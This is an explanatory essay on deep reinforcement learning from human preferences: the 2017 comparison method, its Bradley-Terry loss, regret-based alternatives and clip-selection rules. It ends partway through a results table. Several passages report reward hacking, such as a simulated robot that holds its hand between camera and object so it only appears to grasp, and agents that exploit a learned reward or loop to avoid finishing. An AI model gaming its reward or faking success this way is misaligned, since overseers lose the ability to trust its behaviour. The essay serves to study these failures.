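# Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences: on-policy comparisons and their limits off-policy

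## How an agent learns from comparisons of its own behaviour

Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences trains a software agent on a task for which nobody has written a scoring rule. A person watches pairs of short clips of the agent's behaviour and picks the better clip in each pair. A neural network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices, and the agent trains on the network's output as if it were a score. Christiano, Leike and colleagues at the AI laboratories OpenAI and DeepMind used the method in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) to train agents to play video games and control simulated robots, with at most five hours of human time per task.

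Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error. At each step the agent receives an observation, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. A learning algorithm adjusts the agent to increase its total reward. For example, Hopper, a one-legged robot in a physics simulator, might have to learn a backflip. It observes quantities such as the height of its body and the speed of its joints, and its actions are the torques at those joints. The policy is the rule that turns an observation into the next action, and here it is a neural network. A trajectory is the sequence of observations and actions in one full run, and a segment, or clip, is a second or two of that run.

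The visitation distribution of a policy is how often the policy encounters each state and action. A Hopper robot with an untrained policy twitches and falls over, so it spends nearly all its time in states near the ground and is almost never upside down in mid-air. Once its policy has mastered the flip, the robot passes through that position on every jump. Training has to change the visitation distribution in this way for the robot to learn anything.

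### Why people compare

Researchers at OpenAI took two hours to write a reward for the backflip by hand. The code, given in OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), multiplies a measure of backward roll by a factor that grows with the robot's height and includes two smaller terms. The robot trained with this reward did flip, but less elegantly than the one that learned from human choices.

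Wirth, Akrour and colleagues (2017), in *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, identify four problems that make rewards hard to write by hand. The agent may collect the reward without doing the task, as when a robot vacuum cleaner covers up dirt so that its camera no longer detects any. The reward usually has to guide the learner as well as define the goal, and it is hard to balance the two. Some outcomes, such as the death of a patient in a simulated cancer treatment, call for an infinite penalty, which standard algorithms cannot handle, so the designer picks an arbitrary large number. When aims compete, nobody may know the right trade-off between them. Comparisons spare the designer from choosing most of these numbers, but they do not solve the first problem, because an agent can exploit a learned reward too.

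Christiano and colleagues note that demonstration is difficult for robots with many degrees of freedom and bodies unlike ours. A person cannot easily show Hopper how to move its joints to do a flip, for example, but can usually tell a good flip from a bad one. In *Programming by Feedback*, Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues (2014) rank ways of teaching an agent by the expertise they require. Attaching a reward to every state requires the most, followed by demonstrating a solution, correcting the agent's attempt, and saying which of two attempts is better.

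The evidence for asking people for comparisons rather than scores is mixed. Christiano and colleagues found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores, especially on the robotics tasks, but they report this from experience and did not measure it. Their experiment comparing the two kinds of label replaced the person with a program that gave each clip's exact true reward, so it did not test the effect of human inconsistency. On the robotics tasks, a reward model fitted to comparisons still worked much better than one fitted to the exact rewards, probably because rewards vary so much in size that they are hard to predict. On the Atari games, neither kind of label was consistently better.

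*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes scores as significantly more expressive than comparisons but more taxing to give, and warns that comparisons favour policies with high median performance over those with a high average. This is because a comparison records which clip was better but not by how much, so a rare disaster counts no more than a slight mistake. Rankings have nonetheless remained common practice for language models, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), with ratings often kept as extra information. Graded comparisons fall between scores and strict either-or choices, and *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) reports that they have outperformed the either-or choices.

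All of these formats depend on how well the person can judge behaviour by sight. OpenAI describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp objects but instead placed its hand between the camera and the object, so it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene to help the evaluators judge depth.

### Three processes at once

Christiano and colleagues maintain two networks, the policy and the reward model, and run three processes side by side.

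One part of the method is ordinary reinforcement learning with a substitute reward. The policy controls Hopper, a simulated robot, and produces trajectories. The reward model assigns a reward to every step, and a standard algorithm updates the policy to increase the total reward. "Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences" used trust region policy optimization (TRPO) for the robots and advantage actor-critic (A2C) for the Atari games. Both are policy gradient methods, chosen because they cope well with a reward that keeps changing during training.

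Meanwhile a program takes pairs of segments from these trajectories and sends them to a person, favouring pairs for which the predictions of several reward models differ. The person watches two clips of one to two seconds and answers that the left is better, the right is better, they tie, or it is impossible to tell. Answering takes three to five seconds on average. The clips generally begin in different situations, which makes them awkward to compare. For the Atari games, the instructions were to ignore how the agent had got into its position and judge only what happened in the clip.

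The third process refits the reward model to the answers collected so far, so that the clips people prefer receive higher total reward, and sends the updated model back to the agent. The three processes run without waiting for one another.

With Hopper, a person might first compare a clip of the robot falling on its face with one of it tipping over backwards, and pick the second. The reward model would then give backward rotation a higher score, the policy would tip backwards more often, and the next clips would include some half-turns. The person could then compare half-turns, but couldn't judge landings until the robot rotated far enough to land.

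For the robotics tasks in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, the authors collected a quarter of all comparisons from a randomly initialised policy, or 175 from a budget of 700. They then roughly halved the rate of questions each time the amount of experience doubled. They wanted a usable reward model from the start, but also enough labels left to correct it when the agent reached new states. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) describes the same cycle of sampling comparisons of recent behaviour, fitting the reward model and training the policy. Such comparisons are on-policy because they show the behaviour of the current policy or a recent version of it.

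A person sees very little of what the agent does. Training the backflip took about 900 comparisons, while the policy went through about 70 hours of simulated experience. At 1.5 seconds a clip, 900 pairs make 45 minutes of footage, or roughly one per cent of the total. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) gives a smaller share for the method in general, around 0.1% of the agent's behaviour. For the rest, the agent trains on rewards that the reward model extrapolates from the judged clips.

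### The forerunners

The loop predates 2017. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2011), in *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, tried a version on a robot in a maze and on a pair of interacting robots. They were motivated by swarm robotics, where the goal concerns the whole swarm and nobody can say what reward a single robot should get. In their method, the robot demonstrates a policy, an expert ranks the demonstration against the best one so far, and the robot updates its estimate of the expert's preferences before it tries again.

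In *APRIL*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) added a rule for choosing demonstrations informative to rank. They described each trajectory by the fraction of time it spent in each of a set of situations, a small empirical visitation distribution, and learned a linear value over those fractions. A couple of dozen rankings were enough to learn a competent policy on two small benchmark problems, though the rankings came from a formula rather than an expert.

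In the same year, Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli objected in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* that such trajectories must be long enough to approximate how often the policy visits each state, which makes them demanding for a person to watch. They instead showed pairs of short runs from a common starting state and inferred a hidden target policy from the answers. Their method learned the target on all four of their benchmark tasks, again with a simulated expert. By 2014 the Akrour group had added an explicit model of the user's mistakes and applied its method to Nao, a humanoid robot. Nao needed 10 rounds of feedback to reach a target posture in a 13-state version of the problem and 24 in a 20-state version.

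Christiano and colleagues say that their basic approach follows the Akrour group's and that their way of asking for preferences follows Wilson's, but they worked at a much larger scale. The Akrour group had worked with at most four degrees of freedom in continuous tasks, and could treat the reward as a weighted sum of hand-coded features. The 2017 tasks included robots with dozens of degrees of freedom and Atari games with no hand-coded features, so both the policy and the reward model had to be deep networks. Such networks need far more labels, and short clips made it practical to collect them. The experiments used about a hundred times as many comparisons as the Akrour group's but less than ten times as much human time. Most of the people who made the comparisons were contractors given a one- or two-sentence description of the task.

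### What the 2017 experiments found

To measure success, the researchers took tasks that already had a reward and hid it from the agent. Many simulated robotics tasks end the episode when the robot falls, from which the agent could learn that falling is bad, so they removed that signal too. They also blacked out the score in the Atari games. They then compared training on human comparisons, on comparisons from a simulated labeller (a program that always prefers the clip with more true reward), and on the true reward itself.

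On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 comparisons brought the agents close to the performance of ordinary reinforcement learning, though training was less stable. With 1,400 simulated comparisons, they did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward. The authors guess that the learned reward is easier to learn from because it gives credit to behaviour that usually leads to reward later. Human answers ranged from half as efficient as simulated ones to equally efficient. On Ant, a four-legged robot, human answers were clearly better, apparently because people were told to prefer a robot that was standing upright.

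These comparisons between people and programs deserve some caution because each human curve comes from a single run, while the other curves are averages of five, and one of the authors supplied the answers for two of the eight tasks. The overall pattern is more convincing than the result on any one robot.

The seven Atari games were harder, even with 5,500 human comparisons each. On BeamRider and Pong, 3,300 simulated comparisons matched or nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning. On Seaquest and Qbert, simulated comparisons got near that level more slowly, and on SpaceInvaders and Breakout they never reached it, though the agents improved substantially. Human answers generally did as well as the same number of simulated ones or slightly worse. They fell further behind on Qbert, where the agent trained on them never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game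 are confusing. Leike and colleagues judge the results more harshly than the paper does, saying the system "failed to work at all" on Qbert and Breakout. Enduro, a racing game, was the exception in people's favour. Random exploration rarely overtakes another car, so the standard algorithm had little reward to learn from. People rewarded any progress towards passing, and the agent trained on their choices beat the standard algorithm.

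The backflip had no true reward to measure success against. The simulated robot Hopper learned to flip, land upright and repeat after 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. Another simulated robot, Half-Cheetah, learned to move forward on one leg from 800 comparisons. An Enduro agent learned from about 1,300 to stay level with other cars instead of passing them, though it had trouble when the background changed. The authors gave this feedback themselves and judged the results by eye, which is weaker evidence than a hidden score but does test the method on the kind of task it was designed for.

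### Two meanings of "off-policy"

The term off-policy causes confusion here because researchers apply it to two different things. An off-policy state is one that the current policy seldom or never reaches, such as the top of a backflip for a Hopper that can barely stand. An off-policy algorithm can learn from stored data, including data from earlier or quite different policies. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) are referring to stored data in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* when they train a simulator on "off-policy data", which they collected by running random policies.

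Data can be off-policy without containing off-policy states, which are states the current policy rarely or never visits. For example, a recording of last week's policy is off-policy data, but it may show only states that today's policy still visits constantly. TRPO is an on-policy algorithm because it learns from trajectories generated by the current policy. This doesn't protect it from a reward model that is wrong about off-policy states, because a single policy update can move the robot into them.

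Errors in such states matter even though training uses the predicted reward only where the policy goes, because the policy goes where the predicted reward is high. Leike and colleagues saw this when human feedback stopped early in training. The agent kept exploring, and the reward model could overestimate rewards in situations where it had no feedback.

Suppose that every clip so far shows Hopper tipping backwards and collapsing. A reward for rotating backwards explains the person's choices, and so does a reward for rotating backwards and landing upright. The two rewards differ only in states that the robot has not yet reached. Reddy and colleagues also want a learned reward to carry over to new starting conditions and to recognise unsafe states that a good agent would never enter. This leaves open whether the learned reward must be right only in the states that the current policy visits,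 or also in those it will pass through as it improves, those a different agent would meet, and unsafe states that no agent should enter.

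## Fitting a reward function to the comparisons

A comparison records only which of two clips a person preferred, but the agent needs a reward for every step. An Atari clip in the 2017 experiments lasted 25 steps. Christiano and colleagues used a formula that turns predicted rewards into the probability that a person picks a given clip. They then adjusted the reward model until these probabilities fitted people's choices.

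### From predicted rewards to a probability

The reward model gives each step a number. Adding up the numbers for clip A gives a total, R(A), and doing the same for clip B gives R(B). The formula comes from the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. In their model every competitor has a positive strength, and its chance of winning is its share of the two strengths combined. Christiano and colleagues took the exponential of a clip's total as its strength, so that even a negative total gives a positive strength:

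P(A over B) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B))

Dividing the top and bottom by exp R(A) gives an equivalent form, known as the logistic function:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[R(A) − R(B)]))

The probability depends only on the difference between the totals. Equal totals give a probability of 0.5, a difference of 1 gives 0.731, and a difference of 5 gives 0.993. Elo ratings in chess use the same idea to predict how often the stronger player wins from the gap in points between two players.

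The formula uses a plain sum, so it doesn't matter when in the clip a reward occurs. Christiano and colleagues note that giving later steps less weight would also be reasonable, and *Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning* (Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2025) does so. *PrefO2O* (2026), a method for transferring learned preferences to new tasks, still fits its reward model with the 2017 formula.

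### The loss, with a worked example

The researchers fit the reward model using the cross-entropy loss, which measures how badly the model predicts people's answers. For each comparison, the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's actual answer. It is close to zero when that probability is near one and grows large as the probability approaches zero. Training changes the network's weights to reduce the sum of these losses over all comparisons.

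Before fitting the reward function, Christiano and colleagues changed the formula to assume that a person answers at random 10% of the time. The probability of picking A becomes 0.9 × P(A over B) + 0.05. In the original Bradley-Terry formula, the probability of a mistake approaches zero as the difference in reward grows, but people sometimes press the wrong key or look away even when the right answer is obvious.

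Suppose the predicted rewards add up to 2.0 for clip A and 1.0 for clip B. The plain formula gives a probability of 0.731 that the human prefers A, and allowing for random answers lowers this to 0.708. The table shows the result for each possible answer. The last column is the slope of the loss, which determines how strongly training changes the two totals.

| Answer | Loss | Effect on predicted rewards | Strength of push |
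|---|---|---|---|
| A is better | 0.345 | A's rise, B's fall | 0.25 |
| B is better | 1.231 | A's fall, B's rise | 0.61 |
| Tie | 0.788 | A's fall, B's rise | 0.18 |
| Cannot compare | none | no change | none |

The model predicted that the person would pick A, so the answer "B is better" changes the rewards more than twice as much as "A is better" would. For a tie, the loss is the average of the losses for those two answers. This average is lowest when the clips' total rewards are equal, so training on a tie brings the totals closer together. If the person cannot compare the clips, the comparison is left out of the data.

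In Atari games where points are rare, both clips often contain no reward, and the simulated labeller then declares a tie. Christiano and colleagues found that ties still carried significant information as long as they were not too common. They also asked their contractors to answer "can't tell" only when the clips truly confused them.

The allowance for random answers matters most when the reward model is confident. Suppose A's total is 10 higher than B's and the person picks B. Under the plain formula, the loss would be 10 and its gradient would be close to its maximum. With the 10% allowance, the loss is just under 3 and the gradient is nearly zero, so the answer barely changes the model. This limits the harm from accidental answers, but it also means that a person who notices a real error in a very confident model can do little to correct it.

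Because the total is a sum, training pushes the predicted reward at every step in a clip equally. Suppose a person prefers a clip in which Hopper makes a half-turn and then lands on its head. Training raises the predicted reward for both the half-turn and the bad landing. The model can learn to score the two differently only from other comparisons, with bad landings that follow no half-turn or half-turns that end well.

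### The working details of 2017

Christiano and colleagues trained an ensemble, or group, of three reward models. They fitted each model to its own bootstrap sample, drawn at random from the comparisons with replacement until it was as large as the full set, so some comparisons appeared more than once and others not at all. The models' predictions tend to differ where labels are scarce, which helps in choosing which clips to show people and, in some later methods, in lowering uncertain rewards. The researchers trained the agent on the average of the three models' rewards, after putting them on the same scale so that the model with the largest numbers wouldn't dominate.

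A network that learns from 700 comparisons can easily memorise them, and Khorasani and colleagues point out that any overfitting passes directly into the policy. To guard against this, Christiano and colleagues held out a fraction 1/e of the comparisons, about 37%, for testing each model. They also penalised large weights in the network (regularisation), adjusting the penalty to keep the loss on the held-out comparisons between 1.1 and 1.5 times the loss on the training comparisons. A higher ratio suggests that the network is memorising, while a ratio close to 1 suggests that the penalty is too strong for it to learn the details.

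The researchers then shifted and rescaled the predicted rewards to have a mean of zero and a fixed standard deviation. They did this because the comparisons do not determine the reward's zero point, and because the agent's learning algorithm works best when the size of the rewards suits its settings. The standard deviation was 1 for the robots and 0.05 for the Atari games. With 0.05, the researchers could keep the settings they used for the real game score.

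Two further precautions applied only to the Atari games. The reward model trained for 200 passes on the first batch of comparisons before the agent started learning, because an agent that follows an untrained reward model may learn a bad policy that it can't unlearn. The reward model also learned only from the latest 3,000 labels, so that answers about the agent's old behaviour would not outweigh those about its new behaviour.

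The researchers chose clip lengths to make efficient use of people's time. With very short clips, people spent most of their time working out what was happening. With longer clips, the time they needed grew in proportion to the length. Longer clips gave more information per clip but less per frame, so the researchers looked for the shortest length at which judging time was already proportional to length. They settled on 1.5 seconds for the robotics tasks, which is between 15 and 60 steps depending on the task, and 1.7 seconds for Atari. Comparing single frames on the robotics tasks led to much worse performance, and they estimate that matching the results from clips would have taken significantly more comparisons.

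The form of the loss also helps to explain why comparisons clearly outperformed exact scores only on the robotics tasks. The researchers fitted the scores by minimising squared error, which gives the most weight to the few clips with very large rewards. Under the comparison loss, a clip that is clearly better needs only a clearly higher total. On Atari, they had clipped the rewards so that in effect only the sign mattered, which removed the problem of very large rewards.

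### What comparisons cannot determine

More labels would show whether a person wants Hopper to land upright or only to rotate, but other ambiguities would remain however many labels there were. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) groups together all reward functions that would produce exactly the same data. No amount of that data can single out one member of a group, which is a problem only if the members lead to different behaviour.

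Adding a constant to the reward for every step produces such a group. If both clips have 25 steps, adding 2 per step raises each total by 50, so the difference between the totals, the predicted probabilities and the loss all stay the same. When all episodes have the same length, the constant is harmless because it adds the same amount to every possible run.

Adding a constant to the reward at every step can reverse the agent's goal if its actions can end an episode early. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a grid in which each step costs 1 point until the agent reaches the goal. If the goal is five steps away, going straight there scores −5 and wandering for 100 steps scores −100. Adding 2 to the reward for every step changes these scores to 5 and 100. The best policy is then to stay away from the goal,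 though both rewards fit the comparisons equally well. Christiano and colleagues shifted the average reward to zero, which amounts to choosing one of these constants arbitrarily.

Their experiments avoided the problem because they removed early endings, which would have revealed part of the task. When a robot fell over, the episode continued and the hidden true reward included a penalty. The Atari agents received no signal when a life or a game ended. Knox and colleagues suggest that the ambiguity over the constant may also explain why fixed-length episodes are so common in this research. In their own grid worlds with early endings, reward models fitted to summed rewards performed catastrophically badly without a correction.

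One correction is to pad episodes that end early with steps worth zero reward. The constant then no longer cancels when only one of the two clips contains padding. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, found that padding made a large difference but did not remove the bias entirely. An agent that can repeat a loop and gain predicted reward each time has an incentive never to finish, while an agent that loses reward on every loop has an incentive to end the episode. When tasks can end early, it is therefore worth checking for such loops.

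Doubling every reward leaves the best policy unchanged but makes the predicted answers more certain, so a 73.1% preference becomes 88.1%. The best-fitting scale therefore depends on how consistently people choose the clip with the higher total reward. If they always did, the fit of the plain formula would keep improving as the rewards grew, and only the regularisation would limit their size.

People's inconsistency even carries information that perfect answers lack. Knox and colleagues (2022) describe a choice between a safe action worth 0 and a gamble with an even chance of winning a prize or losing 10 points. The gamble is worth taking if the prize is 11 but not if it is 9. A perfectly consistent person who compares outcomes gives the same answers in both cases, preferring the prize to the safe outcome and the safe outcome to the loss. Mistakes can in principle reveal the difference, because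 people make fewer of them when more is at stake. In practice, the mistakes may be too rare to use. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, with rewards on this scale, a person would wrongly choose the safe outcome over the prize about 17 times in a million if the prize is 11, and 123 times in a million if it is 9.

### What people judge when they compare clips

The formula also assumes that people prefer the clip with more total reward. Researchers call this total the partial return because it covers only part of an episode. Christiano and colleagues told people to judge only what happens in the clip, for both the robots and the Atari games, which fits this assumption.

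Knox and colleagues doubt that people judge this way. They describe two clips: in the first, a car speeds towards a brick wall, but the clip stops just before the crash; in the second, a car escapes a crash with only a scrape. The first clip contains more reward, because nothing bad has happened yet, but most people would prefer the second. In their 2022 paper, they propose that people judge by regret, which is how far the behaviour falls short of the best available.

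The regret of a step is the value of the state minus the value of the action taken, so the best action has zero regret. The value of a state is the total future reward that the best possible policy would collect from there. The value of an action is the total future reward if the agent takes that action and acts perfectly afterwards. The regret of a clip is the sum of the regrets of its steps. The probability formula stays the same, except that minus the regret replaces the summed reward.

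In the grid where each step has a reward of −1, two clips might start in the same place, with one agent taking two steps towards the goal and the other taking two steps away. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the 2017 formula gives each a probability of 0.5 of being preferred. The agent that walked away has used two steps and is now two steps further from the goal, so its regret is 4. The agent that walked towards the goal has a regret of 0, and the regret formula gives its clip a probability of 0.98.

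To test which formula describes people better, Knox and colleagues recruited workers online to compare routes of a delivery van on a 10-by-10 grid. They first taught the workers the rewards as amounts of money, then collected 1,812 comparisons from 50 people. Regret fits these answers better than partial return, with an average loss of 0.57 compared with 0.62, while guessing gives 0.69. Neither formula predicts individual answers well, since partial return typically assigned the person's actual answer a probability of about 0.54, and regret about 0.57.

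The regret model's advantage was larger when the researchers used the answers to train agents. With few comparisons, reward functions fitted under the regret model led to near-optimal behaviour more often than those fitted under the partial return model. With many comparisons, both models led to near-optimal behaviour, but the partial return model did so only after the researchers collected a second batch of comparisons specifically to improve it. With the first batch alone, it did worse than acting at random.

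The wording of the question also makes a difference. In further experiments with the delivery grid, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, 2025) asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?", and the answers moved slightly but significantly towards partial return. Asking which path reflected better decision-making moved them towards regret, but not significantly. Training people to calculate one of the two quantities had a much stronger effect on the same task. When people trained on the delivery grid then judged a different game, only the training in partial return carried over, perhaps because regret is tiring to work out. With only nine or ten people in each of these groups, the small effects are uncertain. Still, they give some reason to think that the 2017 instructions brought people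 closer to the formula.

The usual simulated labeller picks the clip with more reward, so it represents people poorly if they judge by regret. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) therefore avoids this labeller and simulates people who compare whole trajectories and account for expected future reward.

### Objections to regret

Judging regret is demanding because the person has to know what the best policy would do. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) shows what can go wrong, using the example of a robot looking for treasure on a grid. Suppose a person wrongly believes that a robot leaving the grid on the left reappears on the right, next to the treasure. They will prefer clips in which it heads left. If the agent has a correct model of the grid, which does not wrap around, and interprets the person's choices as judgements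 of regret, it will infer that there is a large reward at the left edge.

Marklund and Van Roy propose a different score, the bootstrapped return, which is the reward in the clip plus the person's own estimate of what will follow. The learning algorithm fits the reward and this estimate as two separate functions. The mistaken belief about the left edge ends up in the estimate, which the agent can discard, and the reward still leads the agent to the treasure. They prove that the learned reward matches the person's goals if the person's choices between clips are consistent with their preferences over long-run outcomes. The method also recovers a suitable reward from people who judge by partial return.

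One piece of evidence they cite that people take the future into account is weaker than it looks. They note that the reward models of 2017 assigned reward to behaviour that usually leads to reward later. But Christiano and colleagues observed this in agents trained on 1,400 simulated comparisons, and the simulated labeller counted only the reward inside each clip. A likelier explanation is that training adjusts the predicted reward for every step in a clip equally, so the steps just before a reward are also rated higher.

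*Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (2025) objects that learning methods based on regret treat every clip as though the best policy had produced it. On-policy clips come from an agent still in training, whose policy is much worse, so these methods may attribute a bad outcome to chance when the agent caused it. The paper proposes recording which policy produced each clip and measuring regret relative to that policy. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) adapts the approach to language models and argues that regret is still the better model where chance plays no part.

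### What a reward model learns from the wrong assumption

Knox and colleagues explain in their 2024 paper why the 2017 method works despite this evidence. The method fits a number to each step so that the sums predict people's answers. If people judge by regret, the best-fitting numbers are the steps' regrets with the sign reversed, known as the optimal advantage. The best action in each state gets 0 and every other action gets a negative number. In that case, the method learns how good each action is compared with the best one, although the researchers believe it has learned a reward.

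Training an agent on these numbers as if they were rewards still leads to the right policy, because an agent that always takes the best action collects a total of 0, the highest total possible. Learning is also faster, because the agent finds out immediately how good an action was instead of waiting for its consequences. In small grid worlds, agents learned from these numbers in fewer steps than from the true reward.

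Treating a learned advantage as a reward has two drawbacks. First, a model trained on finite data makes small errors, so the best action in a state may score slightly above or below 0, and in tasks that can end early these errors create the loops described above. Second, reinforcement learning is unnecessary here, because the agent could simply pick the action with the highest advantage in each state. Contrastive preference learning, a method built on the regret model, goes further and fits the policy directly to the comparisons. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) treats partial return and regret as the two mainstream models, and uses contrastive preference learning to avoid the difficulties of reinforcement learning.

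An advantage also depends on how the environment responds to actions, but a reward need not. If the floor becomes slippery, the best way for Hopper to take off may change even though the goal is still a clean backflip. An agent trained on advantages from the old floor could then learn the wrong actions.

### SP3O: judging the policy on the screen

In *SP3O*, Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026) take a position between partial return and regret. They assume that a person judges a clip by the reward in it plus the reward that would follow if the agent kept behaving as it does now. The person needs some idea of how this agent behaves, which they can pick up from the clips, but does not need to know the best policy. Their estimate of future reward can also be wrong by a limited amount.

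SP3O trains the policy without a reward model. In each round, the current policy produces trajectories, which SP3O cuts into clips and pairs at random. Several evaluators compare each pair, and SP3O uses the inverse of the logistic formula to infer the difference in reward from the share who prefer each clip. If 73.1% prefer clip A, it infers that A is worth about 1.0 more than B. It then makes the actions in the better clip more likely and those in the worse clip less likely, while limiting how far the policy can move from the one that produced the clips. Assmus and colleagues prove that, when the policy being updated is still the same as the one that produced the clips, this update changes it in the same direction as training on the true reward would.

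They also derive a rule for clip length, which Christiano and colleagues had chosen from experience. When clips are very short, the person judges them mostly by guessing what would happen next, but the viewing budget covers only a few very long clips, which makes the average unreliable. The best length should therefore grow with the budget, as it did in tests on Half-Cheetah.

When the episodes were longest, SP3O beat three other methods that have no reward model on three simulated robots, provided the clip length suited the task. Assmus and colleagues did not compare it with a method that fits a reward model, so the results do not show that leaving out the reward model improves performance.

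The main obstacle is the number of answers required. The experiments used 50 simulated answers per pair, because a preference rate is hard to estimate from one or two. With 1,000-step episodes and 50-step clips, there were 900 pairs in each of 100 rounds, or 4.5 million answers in total. Christiano and colleagues used 700 human comparisons per robot. A reward model can be wrong about behaviour that nobody has judged, but it also means that people need to judge very little of the behaviour. Assmus and colleagues accept that SP3O suits only tasks where feedback is easy to obtain. They suggest that an AI system or a learned model of people's preferences could supply the answers, but warn that a learned model may bring back some of the problems of a reward model.

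## Choosing which clips to compare

People judge about one per cent or less of what the agent does, so it matters which clips they see. Christiano and colleagues showed people the pairs for which their three reward models' predictions differed most. On some tasks, this worked worse than choosing pairs at random. Other researchers have since tried choosing clips close to the agent's current behaviour, or asking only for comparisons that would help to choose between policies.

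### How disagreement picks a pair

Suppose a program needs 10 pairs of clips to show a person. It cuts clips from the agent's trajectories and pairs them at random until it has 100 candidate pairs. For each pair, each of the three reward models predicts how likely the person is to prefer the left clip. The program then calculates the variance of the three predictions, which is their average squared distance from the mean, and shows the person the 10 pairs with the highest variance.

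For one pair, the predictions might be 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. Their mean is 0.5, the squared distances from it are 0.16, 0 and 0.16, and the variance is 0.107. Predictions of 0.55, 0.50 and 0.45 for another pair would have the same mean but a variance of only 0.002. The program would show the first pair, because either answer will strongly contradict at least one model's prediction. For the second pair, all three models predict that the two clips are about equally likely to be preferred.

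Some later methods use only the mean and pick pairs where it is close to 0.5, so they would rate these two pairs as equally useful. Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) object in *DUO* that this picks many questions that are hard for a person to answer, because the two clips may be about equally good. More answers can settle a disagreement between the models, but such clips would still be hard to choose between. The two rules performed about equally well in tests with simulated labellers, but those tests leave out the difficulty a person would have in answering.

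Whatever the rule, the program can choose only from candidate pairs that show what the agent has already done. Until Hopper can complete a flip, the program can't show a person clips of the landing, even if the three models' predictions about it would differ widely. A person can compare landings only if the agent explores more or the program uses clips of invented behaviour.

### When to ask

Christiano and colleagues set the falling rate of questions by a formula. For the robots, the rate after T frames of experience was proportional to

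2,000,000 / (T + 2,000,000)

The rate of comparisons falls to half its starting value after 2 million frames, a quarter after 6 million and an eighth after 14 million. For the Atari games, 500 comparisons used clips from an untrained policy, and the rate then followed roughly the same formula with 5 million in place of 2 million. Over the first 50 million frames, this formula puts 29% of the comparisons in the first 5 million frames and 25% in the last 25 million.

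The contractors didn't answer at a regular rate. One of them departed from the usual schedule on Hopper, which made the robot's progress irregular. When many answers arrive at once, they all concern what the agent is doing at that time. Christiano and colleagues suspect that this uneven timing concentrated some labels in a narrow range of states, and that it may be one reason training on human answers worked slightly less well than training on simulated ones in some Atari games.

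There is some evidence that spreading questions over a longer period helps. Feng and colleagues noticed that their method took longer than its rivals to use up its questions, which might have given it an unfair advantage. They therefore gave five rival methods a similarly long questioning period on a task in which a four-legged robot learns to walk. All five improved even though the total stayed at 1,000 questions, but the new method still did best.

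### Disagreement compared with random choice

To test their rule of choosing clips by disagreement, Christiano and colleagues replaced it with random choice and changed nothing else. They used simulated answers, 700 for each robotics task and 5,500 for each Atari game, and averaged the results over five runs for the robots and three for the games. On some tasks, the agent did worse with their rule than with random choice. They call the rule a crude approximation to the reward model's uncertainty.

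A year later, several of the same researchers stopped using uncertainty to choose clips. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents on nine games and chose the clips uniformly at random. They still thought uncertainty would be the ideal basis for choosing, but the 2017 method of estimating it had not improved on random choice and had slowed down updates to the reward model.

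Other researchers have had better results with rules based on uncertainty. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) concludes that such rules often seem to do better than random choice. The survey also lists qualities of a good question that variance across three models doesn't measure, such as whether it is easy to answer, whether it differs from the others in the batch, and whether the program can find it quickly enough that the person doesn't have to wait.

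### Keeping the questions close to current behaviour

*Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2024) offers a possible reason why seemingly informative questions help so little. Many methods since 2017 use off-policy algorithms. One of them, PEBBLE, a widely used method from 2021, draws on its store of past trajectories both to train the policy and to choose clips for comparison. Some of these clips show behaviour the agent has since abandoned. Answers about them may make the reward model more accurate overall, but they don't help the agent with what it is doing now. Hu and colleagues call this problem query-policy misalignment.

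In one demonstration, an agent had to cross a flat square from (1, 1) to (10, 10). It could move up to one unit along each axis per step, so the fastest route took nine steps. The true reward was minus the distance to the goal. A simulated labeller answered only eight questions, one at a time, about clips of five steps each. When PEBBLE chose clips at random or by disagreement, they typically came from places that the current policy didn't visit. When it chose only recent clips, the agent learned much better. The learned reward differed from the true one, but it guided the agent towards the goal and penalised detours more heavily than the true reward did.

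Hu and colleagues propose QPA (query-policy alignment), a small modification of PEBBLE. In their experiments, PEBBLE chose the pairs of clips that its reward models disagreed about most, from its latest 100 trajectories. On most tasks QPA chooses pairs at random from the latest 10, and it needs only one reward model because it doesn't measure disagreement. When it trains the policy, it draws half of the steps from these recent trajectories and half from the whole store, so the agent learns more from the states that the latest answers cover. QPA also cuts 20 pairs of shorter snippets from each pair of clips that the labeller has judged, and gives each new pair the same answer as the original.

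The table gives the average final results on nine simulated tasks over five runs. The first six rows show the score, and the last three show the percentage of successful attempts. SURF, another method built on PEBBLE, adds the reward model's confident predictions to the labels. The last column shows the result of training on the true reward with the same learning algorithm.

| Task | Comparisons | PEBBLE | SURF | QPA | True reward |
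|---|---|---|---|---|---|
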